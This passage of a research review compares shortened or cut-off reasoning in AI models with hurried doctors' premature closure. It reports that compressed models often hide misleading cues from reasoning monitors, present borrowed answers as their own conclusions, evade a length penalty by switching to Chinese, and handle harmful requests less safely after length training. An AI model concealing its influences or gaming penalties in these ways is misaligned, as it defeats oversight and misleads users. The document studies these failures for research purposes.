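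The models still disclosed these influences after training. No trained model's disclosure score was more than 0.08 below its original's, although some had cut their reasoning by 70%. Even the shortest reasoning typically began with the user's profile and connected it to the answer, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects." The trained models were no more likely than the originals to tell users what they wanted to hear.

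The other cues were misleading remarks in 150 medical exam questions. Each remark named a wrong option, either as the choice of most colleagues or as the most frequent diagnosis. Disclosure fell by 0.1 or less in most trained models. But L1 with a target of 512 tokens reduced it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

Some of the shortened reasoning left out the cue. In one question, a 15-year-old develops rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, and the correct treatment is dantrolene. The cue was a statement that doctors most often choose another drug, cyproheptadine. Both the original Qwen3-8B and the L1 version followed the cue, but the original gave it as the reason, while the L1 version argued for cyproheptadine on clinical grounds. Among answers that matched the cue, the monitor classified 40% of the L1 version's answers as ignoring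 the cue, compared with 6% of the original's.

Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirmation. One answer said "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma," as if the colleagues had agreed with a conclusion the model reached by itself. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% of the answers that matched the cue. Under the monitor's instructions, these answers count as failures to disclose. That is strict, because a careful reader would at least see that the colleagues' opinion was in the question.

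The loss of disclosure depended more on how far training had compressed the reasoning relative to the original model (a correlation of 0.68) than on the reasoning's final length. Even short reasoning has room to admit an influence, which takes only one sentence. Olmo3-7B under the shortest L1 target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A developer therefore can't protect disclosure by setting the same minimum number of tokens for every model.

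A missing cue doesn't always mean that the reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it may just be incomplete, and proposes asking the model the same question several times. If some of the answers mention the cue, the omission probably reflects selective writing. Suppose 3 out of 10 do. The chance that at least one of three randomly chosen answers mentions it is

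1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 71%

This would help researchers tell the two explanations apart. It is less useful to a company that shortened the reasoning to save money, because generating three answers to find one admission uses up much of the saving.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under pressure*, found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on disclosure. The models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple count finds few of them. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce disclosure and confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. Both results are compatible with the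 newer findings that the harm depended on the type of influence and the degree of compression.

### Refusals and unanswerable questions

Training that shortens reasoning can also change behavior that has little to do with solving problems. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason more briefly with their originals on harmful requests and on questions whose accompanying text did not contain the answer.

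L1 training reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, and raised the share of harmful multistep tasks it completed from 55.5% to 61.7%. But the model became slightly better at recognizing unanswerable questions, from 75.8% to 79.0%. The safety of a model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed, but it recognized only 34.6% of unanswerable questions after L1 training, down from 51.0%.

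Answering a question when the text doesn't contain the answer is like calling a mailing list ready when the opt-out file is missing, because in both cases the user doesn't learn that the model lacked something it needed. Length training can make this worse, as it did for the small model Zeng and colleagues tested, but it doesn't have to, since Qwen3-8B improved.

The shortening method also affects these scores. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise, without any training, lowered its safety score to 63.0%. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety as well as length. This shortened the reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B's scores fell only to 65.0% for safety and 75.0% for unanswerable questions. GLP shortened reasoning much more, so it isn't clear that training on such pairs would limit the drop in scores if the reasoning were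 cut that heavily.

### Comparing the shortened models with hurried doctors

The comparison with hurried doctors holds only if errors rise when the reasoning is cut and nothing else changes. The L1 models allow a fairly clean test because researchers can change the target reasoning length without changing the model or the questions. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 and how much the misleading medical remarks raised its chance of choosing the wrong option they named.

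| Setting | Accuracy in mathematics | Pull of colleagues' opinion | Pull of frequent diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 21 points | 21 points |
| L1, target 3,000 | 87% | 23 points | 23 points |
| L1, target 1,000 | 75% | 28 points | 24 points |
| L1, target 512 | 69% | 31 points | 26 points |

Reducing the target from 3,000 to 512 tokens raised the error rate in mathematics from 13% to 31%, a much larger effect than in most of the experiments on doctors. The same model under GLP got 90% right with 893 tokens, so shorter reasoning doesn't inevitably cause this many errors. A model that learns for itself what to leave out seems to do better than one that must keep its reasoning to an arbitrary length.

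The added errors resemble premature closure only if they also lean toward an obvious answer. The medical remarks make this testable because they suggest a wrong option. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured a remark's effect by taking how often the model chose that option with the remark and subtracting how often it did so without it. The effect of both remarks grew as the target length shrank. In all 25 comparisons across the three models, the trained model followed the misleading medical remark at least as much as the original model did. The largest increase was for Olmo3-7B under GLP, from 25 to 39 points.

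This goes beyond what the clinical experiments showed about hurry and misleading clues. But most of the increases are small, and several come from the same trained model. A colleague's opinion is also a different kind of clue from a striking early finding in a patient's history. A model that defers to a colleague is taking a shortcut, but it may still be considering other diagnoses.

These results come from small models that learned to be brief on mathematics problems, and may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell or to agents that work through long tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a test in which agents pursue a hidden goal during ordinary work, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough.

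The remaining requirement is that the model's account of its work not reveal that it did less. Models trained to reason in fewer tokens met this in part. They still disclosed the influence of a user's views, but under the heaviest compression they often presented a borrowed medical answer as their own conclusion. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not report whether the models' stated confidence changed, so it is unknown whether the models gave even the modest warning that hurried doctors did. Short reasoning is visible to a reader but is a poor warning sign, because GLP also produced short reasoning and usually reduced disclosure only slightly.

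## Cutting reasoning off at a token limit

Unlike a length penalty, a token limit doesn't change the model's weights, so it is a cleaner test of the effects of cutting reasoning short. A model can also run out of tokens without giving any answer, a failure that the experiments on hurried doctors didn't have.

### What happens at the limit

A reasoning model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends it, then the answer. If the model reaches the token limit before the marker, it gives no answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, explains how this distorts test scores. Developers copy a limit from a model that doesn't reason at length, the limit cuts off the reasoning, and the grader gives zero for a question the model might have got right. The guide advises checking how many runs hit the limit before trusting a score.

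Some software for running models lets an operator end the reasoning after a set number of tokens and make the model answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this on small Qwen models, which sometimes kept reasoning indefinitely without it. The limit was a generous 32,000 tokens, so the aim was to get an answer at all rather than to save tokens on ordinary questions.

A model forced to answer at the token limit makes a hasty guess before it has finished reasoning. The guess may be right, but if it is wrong, the user sees an answer that looks like any other. A run that stops without an answer wastes money, but the user can see that it failed. A wrong answer after complete reasoning is an ordinary mistake that a higher limit would not fix. A single accuracy score does not distinguish these cases, although only the hasty guess resembles premature closure.

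### Right, wrong or unfinished

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, separate the outcomes with a method from medical statistics called competing risks. Researchers use it when a patient could die of several causes and one death rules out the others. Here the competing events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one. At any limit,

P(right) + P(wrong) + P(unfinished) = 1

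Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. After 1,000 tokens it has answered 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and 40 are unfinished. Over the next 1,000 tokens, half of those 40 end in a right answer and a fifth in a wrong one. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, then,

P(right) = 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70

P(wrong) = 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.18

P(unfinished) = 1 − 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.12

The higher limit produces 20 more right answers, but accuracy among finished answers falls from 83% (50 of 60) to 80% (70 of 88). A company that looked only at finished answers would conclude that the extra tokens made the results worse.

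Suppose the operator keeps the limit at 1,000 tokens and forces the model to guess on the 40 unfinished questions. If it guesses 15 correctly, accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, but the number of wrong answers rises from 10 to 35. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Jiang and colleagues estimate the rates of right and wrong completion from real runs. An unfinished run shows that the model needed more tokens than the limit but not what it would have answered, so they neither discard it nor count it as wrong. In one of their problems, the model must find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Qwen3-8B found it in one run after 1,478 tokens. In another run it miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

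They ran ten models on 1,387 competition mathematics questions, ten times each. These three show how differently models can fail.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's failures are wrong answers, so a higher limit would hardly help it. More than four fifths of Qwen3.5-9B's failures are unfinished runs, and a higher limit might let many of them reach a right answer, though probably at a lower rate than usual. For every model, the rate at which unfinished runs reached a right answer rose early and then declined, presumably because the questions still unanswered late in a run tend to be hard. Jiang and colleagues turned off the models' separate thinking mode, and models that reason at greater length would hit the same limit more often.

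### How much accuracy a limit costs

The best-known figures come from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding an average. It compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length.

| Model and limit | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 |
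| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 1,024-token limit | 53.5% | 1,014 |

Phi-4-reasoning averaged 1,014 tokens, so nearly every run reached the limit or came close. The model began its usual long reasoning and ran out of tokens rather than shortening it. It still scored 53.5% because the grading software searched the text for an answer, and the model often worked one out early, before the thousands of tokens it normally used for checking. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell further, from 86.5% to 35.2%.

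These scores don't separate wrong answers from unfinished ones, so they can't show that the limit made the models reason badly. But the plain Phi-4 result shows that the tasks needed few tokens. A company that wanted cheap arithmetic would have done better to use the model without long reasoning than to cap the one that reasons at length.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much of the loss comes from running out. They split accuracy at a limit into two parts:

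accuracy = (share finished × accuracy of finished runs) + (share unfinished × accuracy of unfinished runs)

With a limit of 512 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its runs and got 99.0% of those right. For the rest, the researchers took the most likely answer from the incomplete text, often just the last number, and 31.8% were right. Total accuracy was therefore

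0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 ≈ 56.9%

With its thinking mode turned off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, it needed a limit of 2,048 tokens to match that score. At 512 tokens with thinking on, a larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did worse than the smaller one, scoring 18.4%, because its reasoning was longer and only 0.7% of runs finished. With thinking off, the larger model scored 95.5%.

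Part of the problem is that the reasoning and the answer share one token limit. Nie and colleagues reserve separate tokens for the answer and let the model use its incomplete reasoning to write it. On the harder MATH-500 problems, a version of this method in which the model first tried to answer without reasoning scored 74.0% with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, compared with 71.0% when the reasoning and answer shared that limit.

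A token limit also reduces accuracy more than training a model to be equally brief. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 2,048-token limit cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9% and left 93.3% of its runs incomplete. Copies trained to produce responses of about that length stayed within 1.4 points of the original model's accuracy. ThinkPrune relies on the same difference by applying its cap during training.

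### Guessing from unfinished reasoning

To study hasty guesses, researchers have to make the model answer every time. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this with seven reasoning models, six of them released in 2026, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded each model's full reasoning, cut it at various points and asked the model to choose an option based on what it had written so far. If a model had finished before the cut, the researchers kept its original answer.

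| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy | Cost compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 5% |
| 500 tokens | 65.5% | 22% |
| 1,500 tokens | 71.7% | 38% |
| 4,000 tokens | 75.0% | 58% |
| 16,000 tokens | 76.8% | 88% |
| No limit | 76.9% | 100% |

Every run here produced an answer, except a few that failed for technical reasons, so the drop from 76.9% to 71.7% at 1,500 tokens comes from guesses that were worse than the finished answers would have been. This drop is much smaller than those of Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-8B. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that a large part of those earlier losses came from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

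The loss also depended heavily on the subject. At 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.9% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only from 95.1% to 94.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the much harder MedXpertQA, the models' accuracy was 48.9% without a limit and fell by just 1.4 points, so the small losses on medical questions can't be explained only by the questions being easy. Perhaps medical questions depend more on what a model knows than on long derivations, much as ALQahtani suggested of the difficult Canadian cases.

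Incomplete reasoning might be worse than none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right when it answered directly, but 17% when it had half its usual tokens to reason. Su and colleagues suspect that incomplete reasoning misleads a model into a wrong answer. Grok 4.1, however, still got 80% to 90% right with 30% of its usual tokens.

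But a model that runs out of tokens before answering would get the same low score, and Su and colleagues count only right answers. The published percentages all match whole numbers out of 30, so each is probably based on about 30 problems. In the experiment that forced an answer, 500 tokens of reasoning raised average accuracy by 12 points compared with no reasoning, so running out of tokens is the likelier explanation for much of DeepSeek's drop.

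Partial reasoning sometimes misleads. Wang, Xue and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna choose answers after reading part of another model's reasoning. When it saw only text from the first tenth, 10.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 7.4% changed from right to wrong. When it saw text from the end of the complete reasoning, 24.2% changed from wrong to right and 5.1% from right to wrong. An operator who looked only at the net gain of 2.8 percentage points from early reasoning would miss the correct answers that became wrong.

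Lowering the effort setting may be a better way to cut costs than imposing a token limit, because the model can plan for a shorter answer. On the simple tasks from 2025, GPT-5 scored 84% at minimal effort, 96% at low, and 97% at medium and high. The smaller GPT-5-nano scored 52% at minimal and 93% at low. Almost all of the drop in scores came at the minimal setting, but these easy tasks don't measure how much higher effort helps on hard ones.

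There is less evidence for 2026 models. Every run in Saxton's comparison of effort levels earned full marks, so it doesn't show how effort affects accuracy on harder tasks. Wang, Xue and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna at low effort with the seven models cut off at 1,500 tokens. A separate decision model picked the seven models' answers, which had worked better than forcing them to guess. Luna cost less than all seven and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. Because Luna is a different model, this result can help buyers choose a model but doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

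### Telling a model to hurry

A token limit restricts a model's output even if the model has no information about it, whereas a prompt that conveys urgency still lets the model write as much as before. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Urgent wording shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on grade-school mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA Diamond.

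Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets. On GPQA Diamond it rose for at least five of the six models, including from 59.5% to 62.4% for QwQ-32B. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that urgency may steer models toward more efficient reasoning, but their results give some reason to doubt this. The largest relative gain, from 33.8% to 38.0%, was for a distilled version of Llama whose answers became only 0.8% shorter. That gain is about eight of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so chance could account for some of it, even though the researchers repeated each test five times.

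Asking directly for brevity has a stronger effect. When Srivastava and colleagues told Phi-4-reasoning to answer in minimal tokens without explanation, its output fell by 63%, to 2,235 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.3%. Accuracy fell far more under the 1,024-token limit, although the model also had only about half as many tokens there. An instruction lets the model choose what to omit, instead of always losing the end of its output as it does under a limit.

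Wang, Bai and colleagues also built a game in which tokens did use up time. A model had to find a bomb on a grid before it went off, and 500 tokens of reasoning might take five seconds off the clock. Two of the four models tested, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less at each step as time ran down. The game is closer to a doctor's situation than a hidden limit is, because the constraint was real and the model was given information about how much time was left.

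### A model playing a hurried doctor

*Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* describes a 2026 experiment in which Yuusuke Harada, a medical researcher in Japan, told GPT-5.2 Pro to act as an emergency doctor. The prompt described the doctor as either hurried or unhurried and told the model to prioritize either safety or using few resources. Harada ran each of 28 invented cases twice under each of the four combinations, for a total of 224 runs.

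Four of the cases contained a trap, a step that looked efficient but was dangerous unless the doctor first ruled something out. In one, a patient with chest pain might seem to need anti-clotting drugs, but these could be deadly if the real problem was a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery.

| Instruction | Tests proposed | Right diagnosis ranked first | Safety violations in trap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
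| Unhurried, safety first | 4.32 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Unhurried, lean | 3.00 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Hurried, safety first | 3.38 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Hurried, lean | 1.95 | 50 of 56 | 8 of 8 |

The hurried doctor proposed about one fewer test (1.05) and spread its estimated probabilities less widely across possible diagnoses. Safety violations occurred in every run that combined hurry with the lean instruction, and in no others. The right diagnosis was among the top five in all 224 runs, so checking only the diagnoses could have missed the violations.

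The pattern is striking, but the eight violations come from only four cases. Harada's description of the prompts also suggests that the hurried, lean doctor was told to be concise and consider sending patients home, while the unhurried, lean doctor was told to avoid unnecessary tests. If so, the two prompts differed in more than hurry, and the extra wording could have contributed to the violations.

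Even a larger version of this experiment would be weak evidence about limits on computing. The model had as much room to reason in the hurried role as in the unhurried one, and Harada didn't measure how many tokens it used. It may have proposed fewer tests because a busy doctor in its training data would do so, or because the prompt asked for efficiency. Harada accepts that a prompt is not equivalent to human stress. The experiment does support warning companies that writing "be quick and economical" into a medical system's prompt could lead to unsafe plans, even if they don't limit its computing.

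The online experiment with residents gave nearly the reverse result. A real time limit lowered their accuracy, while expecting too little time had no measurable effect. The difference makes sense, because the researchers only told the residents how much time to expect, and a resident who feels rushed can still try to be thorough. Harada told the model to play a rushed doctor, so being thorough would have meant not following the prompt.

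### How far the comparison with doctors holds

Errors rise when an operator cuts the number of tokens and changes nothing else. The forced-answer experiment shows this most clearly, because the models and questions stayed the same and nearly every run produced an answer. The size of the loss varied as much as it did among doctors, from about one point on medical exams to 15 on graduate-level science. When a model ran out of tokens before answering, a lower score is evidence of a badly chosen limit, not of hasty judgment.

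There is much less evidence that the added errors lean toward an early or obvious answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues report how often the guesses were wrong, but not whether they matched the first option the model had supported. Researchers could check this by recording that option and comparing it with the forced answer. Harada's trap cases look more like premature closure, since the model acted on an obvious plan without ruling out the alternative, but the prompt, not a shortage of tokens, produced that behavior.

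Whether the user gets any warning depends on how the operator handles the limit. An empty answer shows that something went wrong, but a forced answer gives no warning if the user sees only the chosen option. The written reasoning can't fully explain that choice, because the model made it after the reasoning stopped. The operator knows which runs hit the limit and could easily add a note that the model ran out of room. This would help the user judge how far to trust the answer, since in Nie and colleagues' test at 512 tokens, finished runs were right 99% of the time and unfinished ones 32%.

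## Letting the system decide when to stop thinking

A token limit sets the same maximum for easy and hard questions. Adaptive compute instead adjusts the amount of reasoning to the question, which reasoning models don't do well by default. *Think How to Think* (2025) compared two small models, one of which reasons at length. That model wrote about four times as much as the other on both easy and hard mathematics problems, but the extra reasoning raised accuracy by only 5.3% on the easy problems, compared with 22.4% on the hard ones.

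Some adaptive systems stop reasoning because one answer is already ahead, which makes them the closest computational counterpart of premature closure. There is strong evidence that stopping when an answer repeats cuts off useful reasoning. The evidence against stopping once the model is confident is more mixed. Nobody seems to have measured whether the questions these systems get wrong by stopping early are the ones that look easy but are not, as premature closure would predict.

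### Models that choose how long to reason

A model can learn to decide whether to reason before answering a question, and for how long. Adaptive thinking in Claude Opus 4.6 works this way.

The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) answered up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions without reasoning, but reasoned more often on harder competition problems. Its direct answers were right more often than its reasoned ones, as expected if it answered the easy questions directly. This comparison doesn't show whether reasoning would have corrected some of the wrong direct answers.

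Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, compared two models that answer questions about images. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose whether to reason, averaged 11.2 steps of reasoning and 66.3% accuracy. VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reasoning, averaged 23.4 steps and 66.6%. DualMind-VLM was therefore almost as accurate with about half as many steps, although other differences between the models may have contributed to this result.

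In this design, the model has to judge how much reasoning a question needs before doing any, which is difficult. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, found no reliable link between weak evidence in a probability question and the need for more thought. *DiffAdapt* (2025) uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question and picks an easy, normal or hard mode. The hard mode also cuts reasoning, because a model can get stuck on problems beyond its ability.

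### A rule that stops the model

An outside rule needs to know what the model would answer if it stopped now. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains how to find out: software forces an answer from the reasoning so far, much as it can at a token limit. This provisional answer doesn't enter the model's reasoning, which can carry on as before. A simple rule based on agreement works like this:

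1. Let the model write another 64 tokens of reasoning.
2. Get a provisional answer from the reasoning so far.
3. If the last three provisional answers match, stop and return that answer.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 1. If the model finishes reasoning by itself, return its own answer.

Suppose a user asks a model for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. The obvious answer is 50 km/h. An invented run might go as follows.

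| Tokens | Latest reasoning | Provisional answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Restates the question | 50 | Continue |
| 128 | Notes that the distances are equal | 50 | Continue |
| 192 | Considers averaging 60 and 40 | 50 | Stop and return 50 |
| 256 | Works out the times for a 120 km road | 48 | Never reached |

The car takes two hours to get there and three to come back, so its average speed is 240 / 5 = 48 km/h. The model would have reached this answer with another 64 tokens.

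*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) reports that a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gave 37 as its provisional answer to a MATH-500 problem ten times in a row. A rule that stops reasoning after three matching answers would have stopped the model at token 256 and left it with 37, but its full reasoning reached the correct answer, 46.

A confidence rule changes step 3. It looks at the probability the model gave to each token of the provisional answer and stops if their geometric mean is high enough:

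confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the confidence is √(0.99 × 0.90), or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.98, the model would keep reasoning. DEER, a widely tested rule of this kind, checks confidence only at turning points in the reasoning, such as where the model writes "Wait." *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, which makes this approach less reliable.

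### Savings and lost corrections

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after reaching their final answer. Stopping at that point would avoid the extra reasoning, but it is hard for a system to recognize the point without knowing what comes next.

Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 agreement rules, which stop a model's reasoning once enough of its recent answers match, on stored reasoning from two models solving competition mathematics problems. The rules differed mainly in how many recent answers were compared, how many had to match and how often the model was asked for an answer. None saved 10% of the tokens while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy, and none met the two looser targets. At a saving of 28%, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points and DEER lost 0.5. CertaIndex, a publicly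 released agreement rule, saved 77% to 90% of the tokens at its default setting but lost 56 to 70 points.

One rule that waited for 12 matching answers still saved 32% of the tokens. In 216 runs, it stopped on an answer that the model would have changed with further reasoning. Stopping lost a right answer in 155 of these runs and kept one in 16. In the other 45, both answers were wrong.

The model often had not settled on an answer when the system took its matching guesses as final, even though the result looks like premature closure. Two annotators examined 134 wrong stops by one model and judged that it had settled on the wrong answer in only 25% of them. In 57% it was still undecided, and in the rest the format of the request had distorted the answer. Early provisional answers also depended on the wording of the request. In the first tenth of the reasoning, two wordings produced different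 answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end.

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself, then checks that the provisional answer is stable and confident. It used 26.2% fewer tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. In the same tests, DEER did well on some models but used 30.7% more tokens than full reasoning on a Llama model, because asking for provisional answers also uses tokens.

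*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing ten methods on five models, with less encouraging results. The table shows accuracy for some of these methods, including Answer Convergence, an agreement rule.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics and science | Qwen3.5-4B, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
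| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 68.6% | 46.5% |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 65.1% | 51.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 65.6% | 53.3% |

DEER and PUMA lost more accuracy here than in the earlier tests. On factual questions, they did worse than the same model with no reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that most methods failed mainly because they stopped the model before it had reached a reliable answer. A company that chose a stopping rule for its results on competition mathematics could therefore get worse results on other work.

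### Early stopping in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, working on all positions in parallel. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that the right answer often emerges well before the last pass. In *Just on Time*, Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) save passes by fixing each token as soon as it is much more probable than the runner-up. Their cautious setting normally requires it to be 90 times as probable, and their aggressive setting 30 times. Both settings lower this threshold next to text that is already in place.

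The method was compared with full decoding on 500 grade-school math problems, using the model Dream-7B. The number of right answers lost can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of repairs.

| Setting | Speedup | Accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoding | 1× | 83.2% | – | – |
| Cautious | 5.7× | 81.0% | 37 | 26 |
| Aggressive | 7.7× | 71.4% | 74 | 15 |

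Kohut and colleagues call one of the failures premature answer anchoring. In one problem, the task is to find how many of 110 coins are gold, given that there are 30 more gold coins than silver. The model correctly calculated that 40 were silver. With full decoding it then added 30 and answered 70, but with early stopping it answered 40.

The cautious setting repaired enough errors that its net loss of 11 answers could be due to chance. The aggressive setting lost about five answers for each one it repaired, so the balance between losses and repairs depends heavily on the threshold. Every type of error also occurred under full decoding, so early stopping changed how often the model anchored on an intermediate number but did not introduce that behavior.

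*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested the order more directly by making diffusion models commit to the answer later. This changed accuracy by less than five points for two LLaDA models and by more for Dream-7B.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking and distinguish it from reasoning that only wastes tokens. In one example, a model correctly counted six bricks in a picture, then wrongly decided that two were missing on one side and changed its answer to five.

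Researchers asked for a provisional answer after every reasoning step and noted when the right one first appeared. Stopping at that point would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA's science questions, and from 58.3% to 91.7% on a mathematics competition.

These figures exaggerate what stopping early could achieve. Finding the first right answer requires an answer key, and a model that keeps switching among four options will eventually reach the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, which lucky guesses can't easily explain. But the harm, though real, seems small on average. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped models at random moments and asked for eight answers each time, the drop in accuracy from earlier to later moments was only 1.2 percentage points larger than chance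 would produce.

Practical stopping rules also fail to capture the benefit. Caldarella and colleagues stopped image models once the answer had stayed the same for two steps. This cut reasoning from 17.2 steps to 5.1 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%.

The strongest case for cutting reasoning comes from questions that contain distractions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

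DeepSeek-R1 did even worse with five distractions, when its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. But R1 chose those lengths itself, and its accuracy did not fall when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. As with the doctors who spent longer on cases they got wrong, R1 may have reasoned for longer because it was confused, rather than the reverse. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when told to reason for longer, but when it chose its own length, its longer answers were less accurate.

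Gema, Hägele and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. A shorter limit may therefore help with a simple question in a cluttered prompt, such as one full of loosely related search results, but hurt performance on a question that needs several steps.

### Questions that look easy but are not

An efficient stopping rule saves tokens on easy questions and adds few errors anywhere, while premature closure would add errors mainly on questions that look easy but are not, like the one about average speed. Researchers could distinguish the two by pairing such questions with similar ones whose obvious answer is right, then running the same model on both with and without the stopping rule. Nobody appears to have done this, though two experiments come close.

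Kohut and colleagues divided their 500 problems into five equal groups by how much the method sped them up, a fair sign of how easy the model found them. At the cautious setting, the error rate was 30% in the group with the smallest speedup and 7% in the group with the largest. The 100 problems with the largest speedup can therefore account for at most 7 of the 37 lost answers, no more than their proportional share. This is evidence against premature closure, although grade-school problems may contain few real traps.

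In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems the models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. A system that reasons less on problems that look easy might therefore save tokens where the model is easiest to mislead.

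The difference is partly because the models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the passage, so they had less accuracy to lose on them. When Akimitsu left out problems a model had never solved, the pattern was weaker and no longer clearly significant. Akimitsu also did not shorten the models' reasoning. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode, so it isn't clear that more reasoning would have protected them.

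How quickly an answer settles is not a reliable sign either. In Mo and colleagues' data, half of the runs produced three matching answers within the first tenth of the reasoning, and early agreement was often wrong. In the diffusion experiment, by contrast, early stopping was safest on the problems where it happened most. Stopping there required a strong preference for each token, whereas the agreement rules accepted any repeated answer, even when the model's confidence was low.

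### Comparing early stopping with hurried doctors

Early stopping can raise errors by itself. Mo and colleagues applied every rule to reasoning that the model had already written in full, so only the stopping point differed. The model lost almost no accuracy with a good confidence rule, but it lost most of its accuracy with CertaIndex.

The added errors lean toward early answers almost by definition, because the rule returns the model's leading answer when it stops. The 155 lost corrections show that this does real harm. It is less clear that the early answers were the obvious ones, as they would be in a doctor's premature closure. Many were guesses produced before the model had settled on an answer.

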